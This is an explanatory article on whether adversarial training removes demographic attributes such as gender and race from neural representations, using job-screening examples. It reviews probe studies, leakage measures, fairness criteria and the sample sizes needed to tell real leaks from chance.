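# Demographic Information That Can Still Be Recovered After Adversarial Removal

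## What does it mean to remove a demographic attribute from a representation?

A neural network that classifies text, images or records usually works in two stages. An encoder turns the input into a list of numbers, called a vector or representation, and a smaller classifier computes the answer from it. The representation often contains information about a person that the task doesn't require, such as race, gender and age. Since the early 2010s, researchers have looked for ways to train encoders that remove this information but keep what the task needs. One prominent method, adversarial removal, trains the encoder against a second classifier that predicts these attributes from the representation. A known weakness of this method is that a new classifier, trained after the encoder is finished, can often recover an attribute that seemed to have been removed.

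The running example is an employer's model for screening job applications. The input x is the text of an application. The encoder maps x to a representation z of, say, 300 numbers, and the classifier uses z to predict the task label y, which records whether to invite the applicant. Each applicant has a protected attribute s, here gender, which the employer wants to keep out of the decision. Most studies code s as one of two values, as do the worked examples below.

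### Why deleting the gender field is not enough

The simplest remedy is to remove gender and name from an application. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, call this "fairness through blindness". It can fail when the rest of the application correlates with gender.

In real applications the correlation is strong. In *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, Parasurama and Sedoc (2021) worked with 709,000 résumés sent to eight American IT firms. They paired men's and women's résumés that matched on degree, field, experience and skills, so that a classifier could not just infer gender from occupation. Then they deleted names, email addresses, hobbies and words such as "waitress" and "salesman". They scored classifiers by AUROC, the probability of ranking a random résumé from one group above a random résumé from the other; 0.5 is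 guessing and 1 is perfect. A simple word-frequency model still reached 0.75, compared with 0.85 when names were left in. BigBird, a larger language model built for long documents, reached 0.82 after the deletions. Much of the remaining signal lay in ordinary details, such as "ballet" and "Wellesley" for women and "forklift" and "scout" for men.

After Parasurama and Sedoc had deleted the 40,000 most predictive features, BigBird's score fell to 0.54, close to chance. But they measured this with the classifier they had trained on the earlier text. A classifier retrained on the stripped résumés could have learned to use whatever cues were left, so the 0.54 shows only that the old classifier had lost the cues it relied on.

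Such cues can change a decision. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés, keeping work history, education and skills identical, and had five older language models estimate a salary for each version. Every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 1.0% to 2.8%. The researchers added the cues themselves (names, pronouns, and adjectives such as "decisive" or "empathetic"), so the result measures the response to a deliberately strong signal. Several of the earlier studies they review found that models favoured women instead.

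### Fairness and privacy

People want to remove attributes for two different reasons, and a leak does different damage in each case.

The fairness motive arises when one party prepares the data and others use it. In Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), *Learning Fair Representations*, an impartial party builds the representations and vendors then train any classifiers they like on them. For example, a job board might encode applications and sell the vectors to employers it cannot supervise. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, distinguish indifferent buyers, who want accurate predictions and do not care whether they are fair, from adversarial buyers, who try to discriminate. Protection against adversarial buyers also covers indifferent ones, because an employer seeking only accuracy cannot produce a larger disparity than one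 trying to maximize it.

When the goal is privacy, recovering the attribute is itself the harm. An applicant's phone might encode a video interview and send only the vector to a company's server, so that the server can score the answers without learning the applicant's race. If the server can infer race from the vector, privacy has failed, even if every hiring decision that follows is fair. Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, wanted both decisions that do not depend on a sensitive trait and data that can be shared with a third party without disclosing the trait.

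### Measuring what is left

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, supplied the terms "leaked" and "guarded". An attribute has leaked if someone can train a classifier that predicts it from the representation better than chance, and it is guarded otherwise. No experiment can try every classifier, so anyone who claims that an attribute is guarded has to name the family of classifiers the claim covers, such as all linear classifiers.

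"Better than chance" means better than a classifier can score without looking at z. With equal numbers of men and women, chance level is 50%, which is why Elazar and Goldberg balanced their data. With unequal groups, raw accuracy can mislead, because always guessing the larger group scores above 50%. Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, took 8,992 letters for applicants to an American medical residency, 69% of them for men. They replaced all openly male words with female ones, then trained language models to identify the applicant's gender. DistilBERT, a small model, was right 63% of the time. Alexander and colleagues describe that as well above chance, but labelling every letter "male" would be right 69% of the time.

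Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the share of women and the share of men that the classifier labels correctly, so a constant answer always scores 50%. DistilBERT labelled 40% of the women and 74% of the men correctly, for a balanced accuracy of 57%. The letters did leak gender, but much less than the raw accuracy suggests when compared with a coin toss. When Alexander and colleagues masked more words that hinted at gender and retrained, the accuracy of a larger model, Llama 2, rose to 69% while its balanced accuracy fell to 50%. A model that always answered "male" would get the same scores. DistilBERT and RoBERTa still had balanced accuracies of 56% and 57% after the same kind of masking, so a test with Llama 2 alone would have wrongly suggested that the gender signal was gone.

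Leakage is a property of the representation, while fairness criteria apply to the decisions made from it. Demographic parity requires the employer to invite the same share of each group, and the demographic parity gap is the difference between the two shares. If the model invites 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the gap is 0.20. Equalized odds instead requires equal error rates, which means the model must invite qualified men and women at the same rate, and likewise for unqualified men and women. A model can satisfy one criterion and violate the other. Suppose 50 of the 100 men and 30 of the 100 women are qualified, and the model invites exactly those 80 people. It makes no errors, so it satisfies equalized odds, but its demographic parity gap is still 0.20.

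Two quantities from information theory describe the leak without reference to any particular classifier. Mutual information, written I(z;s), is the number of bits by which knowing z reduces uncertainty about s:

I(z;s) = H(s) − H(s|z)

The mutual information between z and s is H(s) − H(s|z), where H(s) is the uncertainty about gender before anyone sees the representation and H(s|z) is the average uncertainty afterwards. It is zero only if z and s are independent. Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, and the encoder outputs a single digit, which is 1 for 60% of the men and 40% of the women. Before seeing the digit, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about a person's gender. Afterwards, one gender has a probability of 60% and the other 40%, which leaves 0.971 bits of uncertainty, so the mutual information is about 0.03 bits.

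Total variation distance is the largest gap that any yes-or-no test on z can produce between the share of men and the share of women who pass it. It ranges from 0, when the two groups' representations are distributed identically, to 1, when they never overlap. For the single digit, the best test is whether it is 1, so the distance is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. When the groups are of equal size, the highest accuracy any observer can reach is (1 + distance)/2, as Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021) note in *Fair Normalizing Flows*. A leak of only 0.03 bits therefore lets an observer guess gender correctly 60% of the time in this example.

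Madras and colleagues show that the total variation distance also limits unfairness, because the demographic parity gap of any decision rule built on z alone cannot exceed it. An employer's decision rule is a yes-or-no test on z. If it invites 60% of the men and 45% of the women, it separates the groups by 0.15, and the best possible test, which defines the distance, must separate them by at least as much. In the example, an employer who sees only the digit cannot create a gap wider than 0.20, even deliberately. Madras and colleagues prove a similar bound for equalized odds by comparing the groups separately within each value of the task label.

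When a representation is a single digit, we can measure the distance between demographic groups' distributions by counting how often each digit appears in each group. We can't do this for vectors of 300 continuous numbers, because their distribution is unknown and nobody can try every possible test. A trained classifier gives only a lower limit on the distance, because a better classifier may exist and a buyer of the vectors may find it.

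### Removal as a contest

Adversarial removal trains the encoder alongside a second network, the training adversary, which predicts each applicant's gender from the vectors the encoder produces. At each step, the training procedure uses a batch of applications to adjust the adversary to make its predictions better and the encoder to make them worse. It also adjusts the encoder and the task classifier to predict invitations accurately. Without that last requirement, the encoder could prevent the adversary from predicting gender by mapping every application to the same vector, which would remove all other information about the applicants too. If training succeeds, the adversary predicts gender no better than chance while the task classifier stays useful.

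The goal of removing a demographic attribute from a representation predates adversarial training. In 2013, Zemel and colleagues built a system that described each person by a set of probabilities over prototypes, which are reference points among the data. Instead of an adversary, they used a penalty that pushed the two groups' average probabilities together. Equal averages guarantee demographic parity for classifiers that are linear in those probabilities, as theirs was, but a nonlinear classifier could still exploit other differences between the groups. After training, they fitted a simple predictor of the protected attribute, S. Its accuracy had moved well towards 50%, but they cautioned that this result "is specific to the method of predicting S".

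Adversarial training came to fairness research largely from image recognition. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) wanted classifiers trained on one kind of image, such as synthetic pictures, to work on another, such as photographs. They trained features from which a second classifier could not tell the two sources apart, using gradient reversal, which flips the sign of that classifier's training signal before it reaches the encoder. Edwards and Storkey, who credited later work by Ganin and others as their inspiration, replaced the image source with a demographic group. They hid gender in census records while predicting income, and race in hospital records while predicting readmission. In most settings, they found a better balance of accuracy and parity than the prototype method achieved. They also wrote that a poorly performing adversary "ensures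 there is little or no information" about the trait in the representation. However, their fairness results consist only of their own predictor's accuracy and parity gap, which do not measure what another user could extract from the representation.

In *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning*, Xie, Dai and colleagues (2017) described adversarial training as a game between an encoder, a predictor of the task label and a discriminator, their name for the adversary. They showed that if the networks have unlimited capacity, the encoder at equilibrium removes as much information about the attribute as the competing demands of the task permit. Unlike Edwards and Storkey, they tested the finished representations for the attribute. On three datasets of personal records, logistic regression predicted age or gender about as well as always guessing the larger group. But logistic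 regression can draw only linear boundaries, so this test was weaker than the three-layer discriminator the encoder had been trained against. In another experiment, on photographs of faces, accuracy at identifying the lighting fell from 96% to 57%. Xie and colleagues counted this as filtering the lighting out, although guessing at random among the five lighting conditions would be right only 20% of the time.

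Removal has to be checked after training stops, by freezing the encoder and training a new classifier, called a probe, that is at least as strong as the adversary. The bound that Madras and colleagues derive from the adversary's score holds for the best possible adversary, and they warn that a data owner who trains a weak one will underestimate how unfair a hostile buyer can be. Edwards and Storkey had already conceded that one cannot expect to train the adversary to its optimum at every step. An adversary that scores at chance has failed against an encoder that kept changing to defeat it, whereas a buyer can train a classifier on finished vectors that no longer change.

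## What did fresh probes find after adversarial training?

Elazar and Goldberg trained encoders on tweets with adversarial removal, froze them, and then trained fresh probes on their vectors. During training, the adversary's accuracy had hovered around 50%, the level of guessing. The fresh probes correctly identified the tweet author's race, gender or age group 56% to 63% of the time. Adversarial training reduced the leak in all four experiments but never eliminated it.

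An earlier paper, Li, Baldwin and Cohn's *Towards Robust and Privacy-preserving Text Representations* (2018), used adversarial training to hide writers' gender, age and location from models for sentiment analysis and part-of-speech tagging (labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on). Elazar and Goldberg point out that it reported only the training adversary's accuracy and did not use a second classifier to confirm that the attributes had been removed.

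### The tweets and their labels

Elazar and Goldberg were interested in decisions such as hiring and credit scoring, but they knew of no public dataset that combined such decisions with text and protected attributes, so they chose two harmless tasks using Twitter data. In the sentiment task, the model predicts whether a tweet originally contained happy or sad emojis, which were deleted from the text. In the mention task, it predicts whether a tweet named another user, with the names also deleted. Neither task is inherently connected to race, gender or age. Elazar and Goldberg reasoned that attributes that leak even in these tasks are likely to leak in more sensitive ones too.

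The race labels were inferred from users' locations and wording, not reported by the users. They come from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016), which used 59.2 million tweets with location data from 2.8 million users. For each tweet, the researchers looked up the racial make-up of the surrounding census block group, an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 residents. They averaged these figures for each user and called the result a "rough proxy" for the demographics of the user and the neighbourhood. A statistical model then combined the proxy with the words of the tweets, so a tweet from a mostly Black neighbourhood could still count as Standard American English if its wording fit that dialect.

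Elazar and Goldberg kept tweets that the model had classified with over 80% confidence. They used African-American English as a stand-in for Black authors and Standard American English for white ones. As Blodgett and colleagues note, not all African Americans speak the dialect, and not all of its speakers are African American. So a probe that recovers "race" in these experiments recovers a way of writing associated with race. The labels are also unusually easy to recover because they depend partly on the words themselves, which is why Elazar and Goldberg describe the data as "an extreme case."

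The gender and age labels describe identifiable people. *Overview of the 4th Author Profiling Task at PAN 2016* (Rangel, Rosso and colleagues, 2016) describes how annotators matched Twitter accounts to public LinkedIn profiles. They took age from a published birth date or, more often, from the year the person began a degree, and judged gender from the name and photograph. The drawback is the small number of people. Elazar and Goldberg count 436 users, with up to 1,000 tweets each, and reduce age to two groups, 18–34 and 35 or over.

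Each experiment used at least 160,000 tweets for training and 10,000 held-out development tweets for measuring accuracy. The researchers balanced the data so that each task label and each value of the protected attribute applied to half the tweets. In the main experiments, they also balanced the labels against the attribute, so that a tweet's sentiment did not help predict its author's race.

### Training the encoder and then the probe

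The encoder was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent network that processes a sentence one word at a time and updates a running summary. An embedding table converted each word into 300 numbers before the LSTM processed it. The LSTM's final state, also 300 numbers, was the representation. The task classifier and the training adversary were both small networks with one hidden layer.

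Elazar and Goldberg trained them with gradient reversal, but besides flipping the sign of the adversary's training signal, they scaled it by a number, λ, before it reached the encoder. In effect, the adversary minimizes its own loss, a measure of its error, while the encoder minimizes

task loss − λ × adversary loss

The number λ sets how much weight the encoder gives to defeating the adversary. Its default value was 1.

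After adversarial training, they trained a fresh probe, which they call the "attacker", on the vectors, without access to the tweets or the encoder. The probe had the same architecture as the adversary and learned from vectors of the same training tweets. They call this the worst possible scenario for the attacker, since it had to learn from the same vectors that adversarial training had tried to strip of demographic information. Neither a bigger network nor extra data can explain why the probe did better than the adversary.

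### Leakage before and after

For comparison, Elazar and Goldberg first trained the same kind of network to predict each attribute directly. It reached 83.9% accuracy for race, 67.7% for gender and 64.8% for age. They then trained encoders on the sentiment or mention task, first without an adversary and then with one. The table gives the fresh probe's accuracy in each case. It also shows how far the training adversary's accuracy was from 50% and how much of the leak, measured as the probe's accuracy above 50%, adversarial training removed. Both figures are calculated from the published results.

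| Task | Attribute | Probe, no adversary | Probe, after adversarial training | Adversary's distance from 50% | Share of leak removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 1.0 points | 59% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 3.9 points | 39% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 0.5 points | 16% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 0.4 points | 22% |

The encoders trained without an adversary had learned a good deal about the authors' demographics, although their training tasks did not reward it. The same was true of DeepMoji, a widely used model trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict which of 64 emojis suits a sentence. Probes on DeepMoji's vectors identified race 84.7% of the time, gender 67.2% and age 67.1%, about as well as the networks trained directly to predict these attributes.

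Adversarial training worked best for race in the sentiment task, where it removed more than half of the leak. For gender it removed only about a sixth, yet the adversary's score was within half a point of chance. Anyone relying on that score would have thought gender was among the best-hidden attributes. Elazar and Goldberg describe the adversary's accuracy as around 50% in every experiment, which is slightly inaccurate for race in the mention task. The adversary was still 3.9 points from chance there, so the leak was partly detectable from its score.

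These differences are too large to be due to sampling chance. Random guessing on 10,000 balanced, independent tweets would average 50% accuracy with a standard error of half a percentage point, so even the smallest result, 56.0%, is twelve standard errors above that. The calculation is weaker evidence for gender and age, because many of those tweets share an author and so are not independent.

Adversarial training reduced task accuracy only slightly. Sentiment accuracy fell from 67.4% to 64.7%. Mention accuracy fell by about two points in the gender and age experiments and did not fall in the race experiment.

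Elazar and Goldberg also repeated the race and sentiment test on 166,000 tweets not used in adversarial training. The probe's accuracy rose from 56.0% to 59.7%. They had expected an increase, and it matters in practice because a deployed encoder mostly handles text outside its adversary's training data. They did not run the same test for gender or age.

### Skewed training data

Real-world data are rarely balanced. Elazar and Goldberg give the example of a collection of CVs in which women are underrepresented among managers, so a model can learn to favour men. To imitate this, they built training sets in which the protected attribute was correlated with the task label. In one, men wrote 80% of the positive tweets and women wrote 80% of the negative ones. They still trained and tested the probe on balanced data, because otherwise it could have scored well by inferring gender from the sentiment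 encoded in the vector.

Without an adversary, skewing the data raised leakage of race in the sentiment task from 64.5% to 73.5%, and leakage of gender from 60.1% to 64.0%. Leakage of race in the mention task rose by about two points, and leakage of age hardly changed. When Elazar and Goldberg added an adversary in the race and sentiment experiment, leakage fell from 73.5% to 60.6%. This was a larger reduction than on balanced data, but more information about race remained. An employer's hiring records would probably resemble the skewed data more than the balanced data.

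### Attempts to strengthen the adversary

If the adversary was too weak, a stronger one might close the gap. Elazar and Goldberg tried enlarging the adversary's hidden layer, changing the weight λ, and training several adversaries at once from different random starting points. They hoped each adversary in the ensemble would attack a different aspect of the representation. The probe kept its original 300 hidden units throughout. The table shows its accuracy on the balanced data.

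| Adversary | Race (sentiment task) | Gender (mention task) | Age (mention task) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5% | 60.1% | 59.4% |
| Standard: one, 300 units, λ = 1 | 56.0% | 58.5% | 57.3% |
| 500 units | 56.7% | 58.1% | 54.3% |
| 1,000 units | 57.1% | 58.9% | 56.3% |
| 2,000 units | 58.1% | 56.7% | 56.0% |
| 5,000 units | 56.2% | 55.6% | 60.2% |
| 8,000 units | 57.1% | 55.4% | 59.8% |
| λ = 0.5 | 56.8% | 57.8% | 54.8% |
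| λ = 1.5 | 57.4% | 54.9% | 56.8% |
| λ = 2 | 57.3% | 42.8% | 58.5% |
| λ = 3 | 60.2% | 56.4% | 43.7% |
| λ = 5 | Task training failed | 56.5% | 53.2% |
| Two adversaries | 57.4% | 56.4% | 58.8% |
| Three adversaries | 56.5% | 54.9% | 56.7% |
| Five adversaries | 54.8% | 54.1% | 55.7% |

Two of the entries are well below 50%, and they count as leaks. A vector with no information about gender would give a score near 50%, so Elazar and Goldberg measure leakage as the distance from 50% in either direction. With λ = 2, the gender probe was right 42.8% of the time, so someone who reversed all its answers would be right 57.2% of the time. A small sample of people of known gender would be enough to show that the answers needed reversing. Elazar and Goldberg do not explain why a probe trained on one set of tweets was so consistently wrong on another.

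Enlarging the adversary reduced leakage for gender but not for race. For age, an adversary with 500 units reduced leakage, while those with 5,000 and 8,000 units left slightly more than training without one. Changing the adversary's weight, λ, had equally unpredictable effects. A weight of 5 produced the lowest age leakage in the table, 53.2%, but mention accuracy dropped to 69.0%, from 74.7% without an adversary. In the sentiment task, the same weight prevented the model from learning anything, so accuracy stayed at 50%.

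Five adversaries gave the best results for both race and gender. They also made training less stable, and sentiment accuracy stayed at chance for five epochs (passes through the training data) before rising. With ten adversaries, the model could not learn the task. On the skewed race data, five adversaries reduced leakage to 58.6%, compared with 60.6% for one, and sentiment accuracy fell from 76.8% to 71.5%. On the same data, leakage was much higher with two adversaries (70.8%) or three (67.9%) than with one.

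Elazar and Goldberg give one figure for each setting and do not indicate how much it would vary if they retrained the model. Many of the differences are only a point or two, and picking the best of 14 settings on the same development tweets favours whichever happened to do well on them. The table is good evidence that no setting eliminated the leak, but weaker evidence about which repair is best.

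A developer who reduces only the gap between the probe's accuracy and the adversary's may still leave the attribute detectable. With 5,000 hidden units, the gender probe scored only 1.6 points more than the adversary, one of the smallest gaps in the study, but it was still right 55.6% of the time. The gap was small because the adversary also scored 4 points above chance.

They tried several other changes, including restarting the adversary at intervals, training it for a while before the encoder began to respond, adding hidden layers, and applying dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. None worked better than the main repairs.

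Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, examined why ensembles of adversaries work less well than expected. They used tweets from the same dialect corpus and trained two layers on top of a fixed DeepMoji encoder. The adversaries in an ordinary ensemble tended to learn similar things despite their different starting points, so the ensemble behaved much like one adversary. Han and colleagues added a penalty that pushed the adversaries' internal representations apart. This made training steadier, but a linear probe still identified race 84.5% of the time, compared with 85.6% without an adversary. They attribute this partly to the fixed encoder, which adversarial training could not change.

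More recent ensembles have come closer to removing demographic information. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) tested medical prediction models with nonlinear probes. Without removal, a probe recovered demographic information with an AUROC of 0.961. Three versions of an adversarial ensemble lowered this to between 0.521 and 0.771. The strongest version met the study's leakage limit on the test data but exceeded it on the development data.

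### Where the remaining information was

Elazar and Goldberg then looked for the source of the leak in the race and sentiment experiment. It could come from either of the encoder's two parts, the embedding table or the recurrent layer, so they swapped these parts between an encoder trained without an adversary and one trained with five adversaries.

| | Embeddings trained without adversary | Embeddings trained with five adversaries |
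|---|---|---|
| Recurrent layer trained without adversary | 64.5% | 67.8% |
| Recurrent layer trained with five adversaries | 59.3% | 54.8% |

Probes on the hybrid encoders were much more accurate when the recurrent layer came from the leaky model, and Elazar and Goldberg conclude that this layer is the main source of the leak. Because the parts had never trained together, the hybrids might have been broken, so Elazar and Goldberg trained new sentiment classifiers on them to check. These scored 65.4% and 60.9%, within about three points of the original models. The leaky recurrent layer leaked more with the cleaned embeddings than with its own, so the contributions of the embeddings and the recurrent layer do not simply add up.

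They also examined which tweets let probes predict the writer's race consistently. At accuracies below 60%, many correct predictions are lucky guesses, so they trained ten encoders from different random starting points and a probe for each. At least nine of the ten probes agreed on the label for 946 tweets, and that label was correct for 776 of them. Ten independent coin flips per tweet would have given the correct label nine or more times for only about 107 of the 10,000 development tweets. Some of the 776 contain recognizable dialect, such as "Naw im cool" and "Going over Bae house". Others have a subject that suggests the writer's race, such as "I want to be tan again". A few, such as "Getting ready for school", have no obvious cue.

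Elazar and Goldberg found that words from the consistently identified tweets appeared significantly less often in the training data than words from tweets on which the probes had split evenly. They attribute this to training rarely updating the embedding of a rare word, which leaves the adversary few chances to remove the word's association with one group. The comparison fits this explanation but does not establish it, because rare words may also have been more revealing from the start. Blodgett and colleagues found that 79% of the words most typical of African-American English in their corpus were missing from a large standard dictionary, compared with 58% of the words most typical of white authors. Unusual spellings such as "sholl" for "sure" are uncommon and highly characteristic of the dialect.

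Another possible explanation was that the encoder and adversary had overfitted, fully removing the attributes from the training tweets but not from new ones. Elazar and Goldberg tested this by training probes on 90% of the encoder's training tweets and testing them on the remaining 10%. If the attributes had been fully removed, the probes would have scored about 50%. They scored between 58.1%, for gender, and 64.3%, for race in the mention task, so the attributes had survived even in tweets that the adversary had trained on repeatedly. This rules out overfitting by the encoder and adversary. It does not show that the patterns the probes found hold beyond this collection of tweets, and Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, later found that the gender and age probes generalized poorly to new samples.

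### What Elazar and Goldberg concluded

They concluded that adversarial training is effective at reducing leakage, but that the adversary's score during training "cannot be trusted". They advised developers to check the result with a separately trained classifier, preferably on unseen data. They did not claim that no adversary could ever remove an attribute completely. They had tested one kind of encoder on short texts, and they limited their warning to text.

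Elazar and Goldberg were less cautious about discrimination. They write in the paper that text classifiers' decisions "likely condition on" demographic attributes, and they warn in the slides for their 2018 talk that when an attribute is predictable, "a talented candidate might suffer from demographic discrimination". But their experiments measured what a probe could recover from the vectors, not whether the sentiment and mention classifiers treated the groups differently.

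In an appendix, Elazar and Goldberg argue that a guarded representation guarantees demographic parity on balanced data. This is correct if "guarded" means that no classifier of any kind can predict the attribute. They also claim that it guarantees equalized odds, but this does not follow. Suppose that 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women are qualified for a job, and that the representation is a single digit: 1 for qualified men and unqualified women, and 0 for everyone else. Half of each group has a 1, so the digit can't be used to predict gender. An employer who invites everyone with a 1 will invite equal numbers of men and women, including every qualified man but no qualified woman.

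Some researchers now follow the advice to use a separate probe while training their models. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) applied gradient reversal to the language model Llama 3.1 while training it to summarize hospital records. They wanted to remove the patient's recorded race from one vector, the model's internal state at the last word fragment of the input. They saved several versions of the model during training, measured leakage in each with a fresh linear probe on held-out records, and looked for the version that wrote the best summaries within a leakage limit. On a balanced test with five racial categories, accuracy in recovering race from that vector fell close to the 20% expected by chance. Race remained substantially easier to recover from the average of the model's internal states across the whole input, which the adversary had not targeted.

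## How can a real leak be told from an accident of the sample?

A probe can score above chance because the encoder has kept a general sign of gender, or because the probe has found a pattern that exists only in one collection of tweets. Barrett and colleagues (including Yanai Elazar, first author of the original study) argue that the second explanation applies to the gender and age probes.

They distinguish three kinds of pattern. Prevalent patterns, such as phrases like "as a mother", hold in most contexts. Sample-specific patterns hold in one domain, as when "bling" suggests one age group in reviews of accessories and another in reviews of films. Accidental patterns are coincidences in a finite dataset. An employer should worry about sample-specific patterns as well as prevalent ones, because a screening encoder handles only job applications, and a sign of gender found only in applications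 would still reveal applicants' gender.

### The transfer test

Barrett and colleagues reran the mention task for gender and age with the original code. They set aside 10,000 tweets by people who had no tweets in the training data. They also applied the probes, without retraining them, to other collections: tweets by 100 authors whose gender the researchers had determined themselves, tweets that the crowdsourcing firm Crowdflower had labelled by gender, and blogs, hotel reviews and social media posts from an earlier author-profiling competition.

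| Test data | Age, no adversary | Age, after adversarial training | Gender, no adversary | Gender, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tweets, same collection | 67.86% | 53.45% | 56.79% | 53.74% |
| Tweets by 100 other authors | – | – | 50.92% | 52.57% |
| Crowdflower tweets | – | – | 51.63% | 50.74% |
| Blogs | 50.63% | 55.12% | 50.85% | 49.95% |
| Hotel reviews | 51.03% | 50.26% | 50.44% | 49.28% |
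| Social media posts | 50.32% | 50.16% | 50.34% | 48.34% |

Outside the original collection, most scores are close to 50%. The clearest exception is age on blogs, where the probe scored higher after adversarial training (55.12%) than without it (50.63%). Barrett and colleagues conclude that the original leak consisted of "merely spurious correlations" and would not bias the model's decisions on new samples.

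The table supports a narrower conclusion. The probes on the unprotected encoder also failed to transfer, including an age probe that had scored almost 68% on held-out tweets. Barrett and colleagues infer that even this encoder was not biased, but the test may simply be unable to detect a leak. Similarly, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) notes that when a probe's score falls on a different kind of data, the representation may have got worse, or the data may contain less information about the target. One way to separate these explanations is to train a classifier on the tweets themselves and apply it to the blogs. If that also fails, the signs of gender in tweets don't carry over to blogs, regardless of the encoder.

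A probe can also fail on new data that still contain the information. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) studied probes that predict whether a language model's answer is correct. Probes trained on one dataset did poorly on others, but probes trained and tested on the same dataset still worked. Barrett and colleagues report only probes trained on the original tweets, but a buyer with labelled blog posts could train a new probe on those posts.

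They also asked 28 people to guess the writers' gender from tweets that the probes had labelled most confidently. The ratings for men's and women's tweets did not differ significantly. This suggests that the tweets contained few obvious cues, but a classifier can use cues that people don't notice.

Barrett and colleagues did not retest race, for which Elazar and Goldberg's own check on new tweets had found more leakage, not less.

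The table's first row is the best evidence against an accident of the sample. The probes were not trained on the held-out authors, so a coincidence among the training authors should not have helped to classify the held-out ones. The strength of this evidence depends on how many authors there were.

### How many test cases are enough?

Suppose a probe's true accuracy is 53% and a researcher wants to distinguish it from guessing. A common standard is a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time and detects a real effect 80% of the time. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, also use the 80% figure. If the test cases are independent, the number required is

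n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.53 × 0.47)) / 0.03]² ≈ 2,180

The 0.03 is the gap between 53% and 50%. The square root and the 0.5 measure how much single predictions vary at 53% and 50% accuracy, respectively. The multipliers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a two-sided false-alarm rate of 5% and a detection rate of 80%. With only 1,070 cases, an observed score of 53% would be just significant, but the test would miss a true accuracy of 53% about half the time.

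Tweets by the same person are not independent. If a probe mistakes one of a man's tweets for a woman's, it will probably mistake others. Let ρ measure how alike the probe's results are on one person's tweets, from 0 (no more alike than on tweets by strangers) to 1 (all right or all wrong). With m tweets per person, the researcher has to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For 100 tweets per person and a ρ of 0.05, the factor is 5.95, so the test needs about 13,000 tweets from 130 people. Collecting more tweets from each person helps little, because the test would still need at least about 109 people.

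The gender and age data came from 436 people, who contributed an average of about 385 tweets each to the balanced gender set. At that rate, the 10,000 held-out tweets came from about 26 people. The 95% interval around the gender score of 53.74% runs from about 52% to 56% if ρ is 0.01, but from about 49% to 58%, which includes chance (50%), if ρ is 0.05. The small number of people may also explain why one of Elazar and Goldberg's gender probes scored only 42.8%, since a few prolific authors who reverse the usual pattern can pull a score below 50%.

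The same problem affects the scores on other data. Barrett and colleagues tested significance by drawing subsamples, and marked the Crowdflower score of 50.74% as significant but not the 52.57% for the 100 other authors. Treating tweets as independent gives the opposite result, since 50.74% on 6,400 tweets is 1.2 standard errors from chance and 52.57% on 49,600 tweets is 11. Allowing for repeated authors makes the second result uncertain again. Its 95% interval is about 50.3% to 54.8% if ρ is 0.05, and includes 50% if ρ is 0.1.

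Elazar and Goldberg's warning not to trust the adversary's score still holds, because their race results support it without the gender and age data. Barrett and colleagues accept this, calling their own results "orthogonal to the main contribution" of the original paper, which they take to be that adversarial training cannot always remove bias. They are right that the original study did not establish that its gender and age probes had found anything that holds beyond one collection of tweets. But their claim about the model's decisions on new samples does not follow, because the transfer tests measured neither those decisions nor what a probe trained on the new samples could recover.

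### Features that merely correlate with the attribute

A pattern that holds for new people may still not be a sign of gender itself. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that a probe is likely to use any feature that correlates with the attribute, which misleads people who use probes to detect the attribute as well as those who use them to remove it.

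They prove this for a case that should favour the probe. Suppose a representation contains two numbers, one determined by gender and the other by qualifications, and the gender number alone separates men from women perfectly. The probe can then predict gender without the second number. But common training methods tend towards the boundary with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest examples, and using the second number can widen that margin.

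Suppose four applicants are each represented by two numbers, the first for gender and the second for qualifications: a qualified man at (1, 1), an unqualified man at (3, −1), an unqualified woman at (−1, −1) and a qualified woman at (−3, 1). A boundary that uses gender alone is 1 unit from the nearest applicants, while one that weights both numbers equally is 1.41 units from all four. A probe trained for the widest margin therefore relies on qualifications as much as on gender, even though gender alone would separate the men from the women just as accurately.

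A probe can wrongly indicate a leak when the attribute is correlated with the task label in the probe's data. Kumar and colleagues trained encoders on data chosen so that the encoders would not learn the attribute, then trained probes for it. The probes scored about 50% when the attribute and the task label were uncorrelated in their data, and their scores rose with the correlation. For example, if 80% of qualified job applicants are men and 80% of unqualified applicants are women, a probe that can detect only qualifications will still predict gender correctly 80% of the time.

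Whether that counts as a leak depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to know whether the encoder represents gender separately from qualifications would be misled, but an applicant who wants to keep gender private has lost that privacy either way, as long as the correlation holds among the applicants concerned. In a medical example, Liu and colleagues found that a simple word-based classifier could predict patients' race better than chance from generated hospital summaries that rarely mentioned it. They suggest the clues included other illnesses, medications and social history.

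Balancing the probe's data on the task label, as Elazar and Goldberg did, prevents only the simplest version of this problem, because it doesn't control for other correlates, such as a tweet's topic.

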